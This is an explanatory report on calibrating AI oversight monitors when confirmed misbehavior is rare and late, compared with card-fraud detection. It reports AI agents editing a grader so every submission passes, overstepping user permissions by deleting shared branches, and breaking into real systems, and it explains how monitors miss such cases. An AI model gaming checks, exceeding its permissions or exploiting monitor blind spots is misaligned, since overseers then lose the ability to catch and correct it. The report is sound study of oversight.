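# Keeping AI oversight classifiers calibrated when confirmed misbehavior is rare and slow to come to light

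## What does it mean for a monitor to be calibrated, and how does it lose calibration?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, browsing the web and calling other software, often for hours without a person watching. Most of what agents do is harmless, but they occasionally cheat or do damage. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model was given a programming problem, found that it shared a software library with the program that graded its work, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

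A monitor, or oversight classifier, is a model that reads an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and scores how likely they are to be misbehavior. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors are now the main way AI companies oversee the agents they use internally.

A monitor goes out of date as agents, their tasks, and the ways people try to misuse them change. Confirmed cases of misbehavior would reveal the problem, but they are scarce and slow to arrive. Banks and insurers have run fraud classifiers under much the same conditions for decades. How far their methods can help depends on what fails as a monitor ages, because some failures are harder to repair than others.

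### From score to alert

A monitor's score is its estimated probability that a case is misbehavior. The simplest way to act on scores is to set a fixed threshold and raise an alert for any case that scores above it. The alert either sends the case to a reviewer or blocks the action.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blocking monitor at OpenAI. The monitor is a separate agent that approves or denies actions a coding agent attempts outside its sandbox (the restricted area where it can work freely). In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewing agent, which denies 7. After four of those denials the coding agent continues by a safer route, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Developers also use monitors in layers. OpenAI's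 *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with human responders at the end.

When reviewers' time is the bottleneck, a review budget can replace the fixed threshold, so that reviewers check only as many of the highest-scoring cases as they have time for. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues model a bank's alerts as the *k* riskiest transactions of the day, with *k* set by how many the investigators can check. In most of their experiments the limit is 100 cards a day. The monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which human auditors will read only the most suspicious 1%. A budget rule uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need their values to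 be accurate, as a fixed threshold does.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the property of having the right numbers. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the standard definition, which for a monitor reads:

P(bad | score = s) = s, for every score s

A monitor is calibrated if, for example, about 3% of the sessions it scores at 3% really are bad. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate it with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%, so the forecasts in that band were a little low. A single forecast can't show this because calibration is a property of many cases taken together. One can check it only by collecting outcomes.

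Calibrated scores make it easy to choose a threshold. To minimize expected cost, Silva Filho and colleagues set the threshold at the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative. If a missed bad session costs 99 times as much as a needless review, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the monitor's scores are half the true probabilities, that threshold lets through every session whose true probability of being bad is between 1% and 2%, and reviewers can't detect the error from the monitor's output alone.

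Calibration also makes it possible to estimate how many bad sessions a monitor misses, which may be the larger benefit when misbehavior is rare. A calibrated monitor's scores add up to the expected number of bad sessions in any group selected by score. Adding up the scores of all sessions below the threshold therefore gives the expected number missed. If the monitor is uncalibrated, this estimate is wrong.

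Calibration is separate from the ability to rank bad cases above harmless ones, which statisticians call discrimination. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Halving every score of a calibrated monitor leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but makes every probability wrong. A monitor can also be calibrated without being able to rank cases. If 0.02% of sessions are bad, a monitor that gives every session a score of 0.02% is perfectly calibrated but useless. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) makes the same point about calibrated probabilities that are too uniform to guide a decision.

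Published evaluations of predictive models report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks cases, more often than calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of discrimination and only 36% with one of calibration. Because AUC measures only ranking, a good AUC in a monitor's documentation is no evidence that its scores can be read as probabilities.

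The distinction also determines how much work a repair takes. Developers can recalibrate a monitor without retraining it, by adjusting how its scores map to probabilities or by moving the threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) names the two common techniques, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both can correct a monitor that ranks sessions well but reports the wrong probabilities. Because they normally keep the scores in the same order, neither will raise a bad session above a harmless one that scored higher.

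### A million sessions a month

In an invented example, a developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 200 are bad. The base rate, the share of all sessions that involve actual misbehavior, is 1 in 5,000. The monitor flags 80% of the bad sessions (its recall) and misses the other 20% (its miss rate). It also flags 0.5% of the harmless sessions (its false positive rate). The same arithmetic applies to any monitor.

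Of the 200 bad sessions the monitor flags 160 and misses 40. Of the 999,800 harmless ones it flags 4,999. Reviewers receive 5,159 alerts, and 160 of those, or 3.1%, are bad. This last figure is the monitor's precision. Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = P(bad | alert) = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

= 0.0002 × 0.8 / (0.0002 × 0.8 + 0.9998 × 0.005) ≈ 0.031

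A monitor that flags 80% of bad sessions and only one in 200 harmless sessions still produces about 97 false alerts in every 100. Harmless sessions outnumber bad ones so heavily that even the small fraction flagged by mistake far exceeds the number of bad sessions caught.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be real for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to alarms.

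He concluded that the false positive rate limits such a system far more than its recall does, and the same is true in the running example. Raising the monitor's recall from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 3.1% to 3.8%. To make half the alerts real at 80% recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.016%, a factor of about 31. Some current tests allow a much higher false positive rate than the example does. Hall and Thompson report how much misbehavior AI auditors catch at a rate of 5%, which in the example would mean about 50,000 false alerts a month.

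AUC does not reflect any of this, since it does not depend on the base rate. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on Belgian card payments in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*. Its average AUC was a high 0.946, but the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, was 0.199.

Now leave the monitor alone and change only the base rate:

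| Bad sessions per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,990 | 24% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 14% | 200 |
| 200 | 160 | 4,999 | 3.1% | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 20 |
| 20 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.3% | 4 |

The top row is close to card fraud, where 0.19% and 0.24% of transactions were fraudulent in the two datasets of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. At 1 in 5,000, reviewers using the same monitor would see far more false alarms for each real case than a bank's investigators do. When bad sessions fall from 200 to 20, total alerts drop only from 5,159 to 5,016, less than 3%, so a developer who watches only the length of the queue would probably mistake the change for noise.

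The 40 missed sessions are even harder to find. They make up about 1 in 25,000 of the 994,841 sessions that raised no alert, so a reviewer who picked unflagged sessions at random would read about 25,000, on average, before finding a bad one. For the 1920 forecasts, 123 outcomes were enough to give a fair picture of calibration because rain is common.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the monitor's inputs, in the base rate of misbehavior, or in the relationship between inputs and labels. Each kind degrades calibration in a different way.

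**Drift in the inputs**, or covariate shift, happens when the mix of cases changes but each kind of case stays as dangerous as it was. Lucas and colleagues measured it in 92 days of Belgian card payments by training a classifier, for each pair of days, to tell which day a payment came from. The better the classifier did, the more the two days differed. The days fell into four groups that followed the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. A monitor for AI agents would face the same kind of drift if a developer who had used the agents for coding began to give them web research.

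A monitor can lose calibration when the mix of sessions changes, because in practice its scores are right only on average, not for each kind of session. Suppose that half the sessions scoring 3% are coding sessions, of which 1% are bad, and half are web sessions, of which 5% are bad. The average is 3%, so the score is calibrated. If web sessions grow to 90% of that group, 4.6% of the group will be bad, even though neither kind has become riskier. The monitor still ranks any two given sessions in the same order, but its AUC can rise or fall as the share of easy and hard cases changes. It may also rank sessions poorly if their kind was absent from its training data.

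The **base rate drifts** when bad cases become more or less common but look the same as before. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tracked fraud classifiers through 2014 and 2015, and the number of fraudulent cards in their data rose and fell considerably. The classifiers were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and did badly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. The base rate would also drift if a new version of an AI agent cheated in the same ways as the old one but a tenth as often.

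Recall, false positive rate and AUC don't change under this kind of drift, but the scores are no longer calibrated. After a tenfold fall in the base rate, a session that scores 3% has about a 0.3% chance of being bad. The sessions still rank in the same order, so recalibrating the scores is enough, and a short formula does this once you have the new base rate.

**The link between inputs and labels can drift**, so that the same evidence comes to mean something else. Statisticians call this concept shift. Card thieves might switch from buying electronics abroad to making small purchases in local supermarkets, so that a pattern which once suggested an honest customer no longer does. An agent that used to send data out through direct uploads might start hiding it in log files it is allowed to write to. The developer can also cause this drift by changing the rules, so that an action which was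 acceptable last month now counts as misbehavior.

This is the kind of change that damages ranking as well as scores. The new bad sessions resemble harmless ones, so the monitor ranks them near the bottom, and no adjustment that preserves the order can move them up. The monitor needs new training examples, which someone has to find first.

Real streams mix all three, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a classifier they never updated with one they retrained every day. In the 2013 data, 20% of the 100 cards checked daily were fraudulent when the frozen classifier picked them, and 24% when the retrained one did. In the 2014–2015 data, the rates were 23% and 24%. These differences are modest, but they probably understate the effect of drift, because the retrained classifier was itself learning from transactions at least fifteen days old.

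### Few, late and selected labels

A developer needs confirmed labels to tell which kind of drift has occurred. A label is confirmed when an investigation, or harm that came to light, shows whether a case was misbehavior. These labels fall short in three ways.

- They are few, because bad cases are rare and people can investigate only a sliver of the traffic.
- They are late, because an investigation takes time and harm may surface long after the session that caused it.
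- They are selected, because investigators look mostly at what the monitor has already flagged.

Fraud teams have the same three problems for the same reasons. The larger dataset of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues averages about 185,000 transactions a day, but investigators can check only 100 cards a day. Their checks produce labels quickly, but only for cards that the classifier picked out. Other transactions are labeled as fraud only if cardholders notice and dispute them, and the bank counts any that are still undisputed after a set period as genuine. Insurers, too, can investigate only a small share of claims. An investigation may take months to reach a finding, and a claim that the insurer paid without question usually never gets one. Developers of monitors have started with even less labeled data. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had no labeled agent transcripts to test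 its monitors on, so it had to build its own set.

Selection hides drift the most, as two variations on the running example show. In one month the number of bad sessions halves, from 200 to 100, and nothing else changes. The monitor flags 80 of them and misses 20. In another month there are still 200 bad sessions, but half use a new method that the monitor flags no more often than honest work. It catches 80 of the old kind and perhaps one of the new, and misses about 120. In both months the reviewers check roughly 5,080 alerts and confirm about 80 bad sessions, a precision of 1.6%. They would need labels from the unflagged sessions to determine whether misbehavior had halved or the monitor's recall had.

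## What confirmed cases do monitors of AI agents have, and can staged ones replace them?

Anthropic has published error rates for the monitor in Claude Code, its coding agent, but the miss rate on real misbehavior is based on only 52 actions. Staged cases, in which researchers produce the misbehavior on purpose, are much easier to collect, and some test sets contain thousands. Whether they can replace real cases depends on what a developer wants to measure.

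### Fifty-two real actions

In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode for Claude Code, in which a monitor decides whether to approve the agent's actions instead of the user. When Anthropic developed the monitor, Claude Code by default asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

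Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without going through the monitor. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder this way, because the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the monitor, a language model that works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning toward blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision was to block. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because a persuasive one might lead the monitor to approve something it shouldn't.

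Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of cases:

| Test set | Cases | Error rate | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it tried to delete the ones on the shared server. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

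The false positive rate for real actions is known much more precisely than the miss rate. The false positive rate of 0.4% is about 40 blocked calls in 10,000, with an exact 95% interval (the range of true rates that such a result doesn't rule out) of 0.29% to 0.54%. The miss rate of 17% is 9 actions out of 52, with an interval of about 8% to 30%. If the monitor's true miss rate rose to 25%, a fresh set of 52 actions would contain about 13 misses, which could easily happen by chance at the old rate.

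The first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of cases. Three misses out of 52 would be 5.8%, and four would be 7.7%. The figure could be an average over repeated runs, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, but the article doesn't explain it.

Anthropic also tuned the monitor's first stage on the 52 actions and decided what the monitor should read partly by comparing results on them. The miss rate on new actions of the same kind is therefore probably somewhat higher than 17%.

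How the actions came to light matters more. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or it had been flagged afterwards. This gives the set one advantage over the labels that fraud investigators get from their own alerts. Because employees denied actions without the monitor's help, the set can include actions the monitor would miss, which a set built only from the monitor's alerts could not.

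But the method favors actions that people notice, such as a command that looks alarming. An action that looked routine and did no visible damage would probably not get into the set. Suppose, for illustration, that agents took 200 overeager actions and people noticed 52 of them. If the monitor missed 9 of those 52 and half of the other 148, its true miss rate would be 83 out of 200, or 42%.

The three sets also can't show whether the monitor is calibrated or what share of its blocks are right. Both depend on the base rate of dangerous calls, and Anthropic collected the bad actions separately from the ordinary traffic. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false positive rate, about 29% of blocks would be right if one call in 500 were dangerous, but only 4% if one in 5,000 were.

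### How far can a person's decision serve as a label?

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users and published an experiment on how well people do the same job. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring.

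The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

Testers with no stake in the code may be less careful than developers working on their own projects. Still, Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They evidently read plans more closely than prompts.

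An approval is therefore very weak evidence that a command was harmless. Bayes' rule gives a rough measure, if one assumes that users approve about 97% of harmless commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones:

odds of danger after an approval = odds before × 0.864 / 0.97 ≈ odds before × 0.89

A user's approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11%. A denial multiplies them by about 4.5, but if one command in 5,000 is dangerous, a denied command still has less than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Most denials would mean that the user wanted something else, so a developer can't count them as confirmed misbehavior without checking each one.

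The experiment also provides a test of whether the cases that people notice are easier for a monitor. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Monitor's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 4% |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 12% |
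| All commands | 937 | 116 | 11% |

If the researchers had known only about the 143 commands that people stopped, they would have estimated the monitor's miss rate at 4% instead of 11%. If the 1,053 cases are independent, a gap this large between the commands people stopped and those they didn't would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, and relying on what people notice could mislead even more with subtler ones. The 17% miss rate on the 52 real actions may have the same bias.

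Specialists make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks the simulated tasks it trains its models on. Automated monitors flagged tasks that were broken or open to cheating, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. If a developer retrained a monitor using such mistaken dismissals as labels, the monitor would learn to stop raising correct alerts.

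A denial by the monitor isn't a confirmed case either. Anthropic notes that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

With so few human labels, developers use AI models as graders. Anthropic did this to compare manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode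 sessions.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flagged all 63 in both. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, the share would be 2.4%, although harm was equally common. The pipeline might well flag the two modes at different rates, since agents in auto mode work for longer without interruption. The true gap could also be wider than the one Anthropic reports. Measuring it would require the total number of sessions in each mode, the number flagged, and an estimate of the harm in unflagged sessions.

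### A thousand alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it reported that the monitor covered about 99.9% of the agents' traffic and read their reasoning as well as their actions. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had by then run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions had raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real session had reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious conduct such as coherent scheming, in which an agent pursues hidden aims of its own.

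In five months of nearly complete coverage, the monitor gave OpenAI's reviewers at most about a thousand cases to confirm, and the number of real ones was well below that. The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would recognize scheming, and there was no real example in those months to test it on.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently. The value of that result depends on how many reports there were. With 10 reports, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still catch all of them about one time in 18. With 100, it would almost never catch them all. Employees can also report only what they notice, and the experiment with the 1,053 testers suggests that monitors catch those cases more easily. Statisticians can use the overlap between two sources of reports to estimate how many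 cases both missed, but the simplest method assumes that the sources miss cases independently.

### What staged cases can measure

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is an independent test of auto mode using AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance of software systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves something important unspecified, such as which items the agent may touch. The researchers compared every change the agent made with an answer key. Of the changes that went too far, 81.0% got through (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), compared with the 17% Anthropic had published a month earlier.

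Part of the reason is that many actions never reached the monitor. Of the 253 changes the agents made, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often achieved much the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state. A test that only feeds bad actions to the monitor would not reveal this gap. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the monitor missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

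Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. A later study shows how much the result depends on that choice. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range of tickets but doesn't say whose files it may delete. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

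| Product | Bad actions missed | Permitted actions blocked | Misses once the request states the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% |

None of the three monitors blocked bad actions significantly more often than permitted ones. However, 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, the monitors missed far fewer of the bad ones, as the last column shows.

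A monitor arguably makes no error when it breaks a rule it never received. But Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and by that standard the monitor should have blocked many of these actions. Whether a case counts as a miss depends on which standard applies, and people who label real cases have to settle the same question.

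The study also shows two ways a staged result can mislead. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues put the same 24 bad actions through Claude Code's monitor three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A developer who ran the test once before an update and once after it could mistake that variation for a real change. The researchers also replaced the monitor's model with a stronger one, and misses fell from 10 to 1, which would have looked like a great improvement if they had tested only bad actions. But the stronger model refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the monitor's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 harmless actions from another test, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

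*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 pairs of cases, each matching a case of misbehavior with a harmless counterpart. In each pair, an AI model responds to the same kind of task, once acceptably and once with misbehavior such as writing unsafe code, giving in to a misleading hint, or exploiting a loophole in how the task is scored. For the misleading hints, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it. For the loopholes, they kept only cases that two experts independently judged to be misbehavior. This makes the labels cleaner than those from real traffic, but it also removes disputed cases, which the coding agents' unclear permissions suggest are common in real work.

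The 22 models tested as monitors had miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Training a small model on examples of unsafe code cut its miss rate on that kind of misbehavior from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But on coding tasks where the misbehavior was exploiting a loophole, the same training raised its miss rate from 49% to 86%. After training on all the kinds of misbehavior together, the model still missed 70% of the loophole cases in the test. A monitor can therefore learn to catch every staged case of one kind while getting worse at another, and a developer who tests only the first kind will think it has improved.

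Developers can guard against part of this by testing their monitors on staged cases they have had no access to. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened its monitor against them. Apollo then tested the monitor again on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

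This is what staged cases do best. Because the researchers know which cases are bad and can use the same ones before and after a change, they can measure an improvement without waiting for real misbehavior. The result says much less about how often the monitor misses misbehavior in real use, and Anthropic itself warns against reading the 7% that way. The overall miss rate is a weighted average:

overall miss rate = sum over all kinds of (share of bad actions that are of this kind × miss rate on this kind)

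Staged cases can supply the miss rates on the right-hand side if they resemble real misbehavior, but they can't supply the share of bad actions that each kind makes up. Suppose there were only two kinds of bad action, data leaks that auto mode misses 5.7% of the time and ambiguous maintenance tasks that it misses 81% of the time. If nine in ten bad actions were leaks, the overall miss rate would be 13%. If nine in ten were ambiguous tasks, it would be 73%. There are also no staged cases for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

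For the same reason, staged cases can't show whether a monitor is calibrated. Half of the cases in AutoMonitor-Bench contain misbehavior by design, so a monitor calibrated on them would give scores far too high for real traffic.

### Real cases that took months to find

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration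 error had left the connection open.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it took about three months to come to light. A fourth, a break-in from January, took about seven. Anthropic reported in a September assessment that it had discovered this case in August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, in a set of transcripts that its July search had overlooked. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

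The search that found the first three incidents took about a day, so nearly all of the delay came before the search began. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests ended. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have searched even later.

The incidents were hard to label even after they were found. In July Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had questioned the models further and rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. It then concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had read the evidence in a biased way, and it classed this as misalignment. A monitor trained on the July labels would have had its most valuable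 examples mislabeled.

Even a few confirmed cases can be informative. Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the first three incidents to see which would have caught them. The auto mode monitor would have blocked 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and 7% in the third, and Anthropic judged that it would have stopped two of the three. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. If Anthropic had relied on that monitor to collect its confirmed cases, it would probably have missed the most serious one.

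Anthropic says that before these incidents it had never staged a test that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and offered no solution within the permitted limits. It has since built such tests. In 150 simulated runs, the model from the most serious incident took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, and two newer models did so 31% and 33% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real networks, where they can't show how often the newer models would act harmfully.

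Card fraud has a source of labels that these incidents lacked, because cardholders dispute charges without help from the bank's classifier. Of the three organizations in Anthropic's July report, the two it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. The public repository's security systems automatically removed the malicious software within about an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only by reading its own records.

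Some misbehavior by agents has a victim who will report it, such as a user whose files disappear. But when an agent cheats on a test of its own work, nobody loses anything they would notice. A bank can reasonably count a payment as genuine if no one disputes it within a set period. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to its agents, with a six-month limit, it would have recorded the January break-in as harmless.

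## How does card fraud detection learn from a few quick labels and many late ones?

A bank's investigators label a few transactions quickly, but most labels arrive late, after cardholders have had time to dispute a payment. From 2015, researchers at the payments company Worldline and at universities in Brussels and Milan studied how to learn from both. They found that combining a classifier trained on the quick labels with one trained on the late labels produced more precise alerts than a single classifier trained on all of them.

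### How the labels arrive

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues modeled, payment terminals check the PIN and the balance, and simple rules block plainly fraudulent payments. The bank authorizes the rest. A classifier then scores each authorized payment, using added details such as the cardholder's usual spending, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. When a cardholder confirms a fraud, the investigators block the card and usually check its other recent payments, so one call can label several payments.

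The researchers call these quick labels feedback. For all other payments they assume a fixed label delay of δ days, after which the bank counts any payment that nobody has disputed as genuine. At the end of day t, the bank receives two sets of labels:

- F_t, the feedback: recent payments from the *k* cards that investigators checked that day, with their labels.
- D_(t−δ), the delayed samples: every payment from day t − δ, with its label.

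With a seven-day delay, on a Monday evening the bank has complete labels for payments up to the previous Monday and only feedback for payments since then.

Real delays are longer and less regular. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, describe fraud detection at Microsoft for online shops, where manual review takes minutes to hours but a chargeback (a disputed payment returned to the merchant) can take weeks or months. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, which proposes a warning system that needs no labels, puts the usual wait at one to six months. The Worldline researchers assumed 7 days in most tests and 15 in others, so their results probably understate how much late labels hurt detection.

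### Two classifiers instead of one

The obvious approach is to put all the labels into one training set. But eight days of delayed samples contain about 1.5 million payments, which swamp the feedback from 100 cards a day. Feedback is also a different kind of data. It is more recent and contains a much larger share of fraud, and it covers only cards that the previous day's classifier considered risky. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on each set and averaged their estimates:

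P_A(fraud | x) = α · P_F(fraud | x) + (1 − α) · P_D(fraud | x)

Here x describes a payment, P_F is the estimate from the classifier trained on feedback, and P_D is the estimate from the one trained on delayed samples. The weight α is 0.5. Each classifier is a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees whose combined votes give a probability. In the main tests, the researchers retrained both classifiers every day, the first on 15 days of feedback and the second on 8 days of delayed samples.

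They also tried adjusting the weight α daily according to how well each classifier had just done, but none of these adjustments beat the equal split. Even choosing the best weight for each day with hindsight brought hardly any improvement.

Investigators check only the cards at the very top of the ranking, so a payment normally needs a high score from both classifiers to raise an alert. Suppose a new type of fraud has appeared in the feedback but not yet in the delayed samples. If the feedback classifier scores such a payment at 0.95 and the delayed-sample classifier scores it at 0.20, the average is 0.575, which is probably too low for an alert. Averaging the scores spares investigators some false alarms, but it can also slow the response to new types of fraud.

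The average score is also far too high to be a calibrated probability of fraud, because each tree learned from equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, while only about 0.2% of actual payments are fraudulent. This is harmless when the 100 highest-scoring cards are checked each day, but it causes problems if cards are flagged for scoring above a fixed threshold.

### What the tests found

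In 2015, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues published the first results in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. They used payments from late 2013 and measured alert precision, the share of each day's 100 riskiest payments that were fraudulent. Precision was 0.70 with two separate classifiers and 0.56 with one classifier trained on all the pooled labels.

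The 2018 study covered more than 75 million payments. These are its results for 2014–2015, with a seven-day delay:

| Labels used for training | Alert precision | Card precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed samples, separate classifiers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Every payment of the past week, with no delay | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed samples, pooled | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
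| Delayed samples only | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Card precision is the share of the 100 checked cards that had been used for fraud. It is lower than alert precision because thieves often make several payments with one card, and each payment counts as a correct alert in the first column.

The middle row shows a classifier that learns the correct label of every payment without delay, which no bank could achieve. It ranked payments best overall, but its alerts were less precise than those of the classifier trained only on feedback. Recency therefore can't fully explain why feedback is so useful. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that feedback consists of the suspicious cases that a classifier must tell apart at the top of the ranking, whereas nearly all of a week's payments are routine.

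Two features of the tests complicate the comparison. Each design received feedback on the alerts it raised, so a design that chose its alerts well had more confirmed frauds to learn from the next day. The researchers also left a card's later payments in the data after a classifier had caught a fraud on it, although a real bank would have blocked the card. A classifier that has just learned from a card can probably recognize repeat frauds on it easily, so the tests may exaggerate the value of recent labels.

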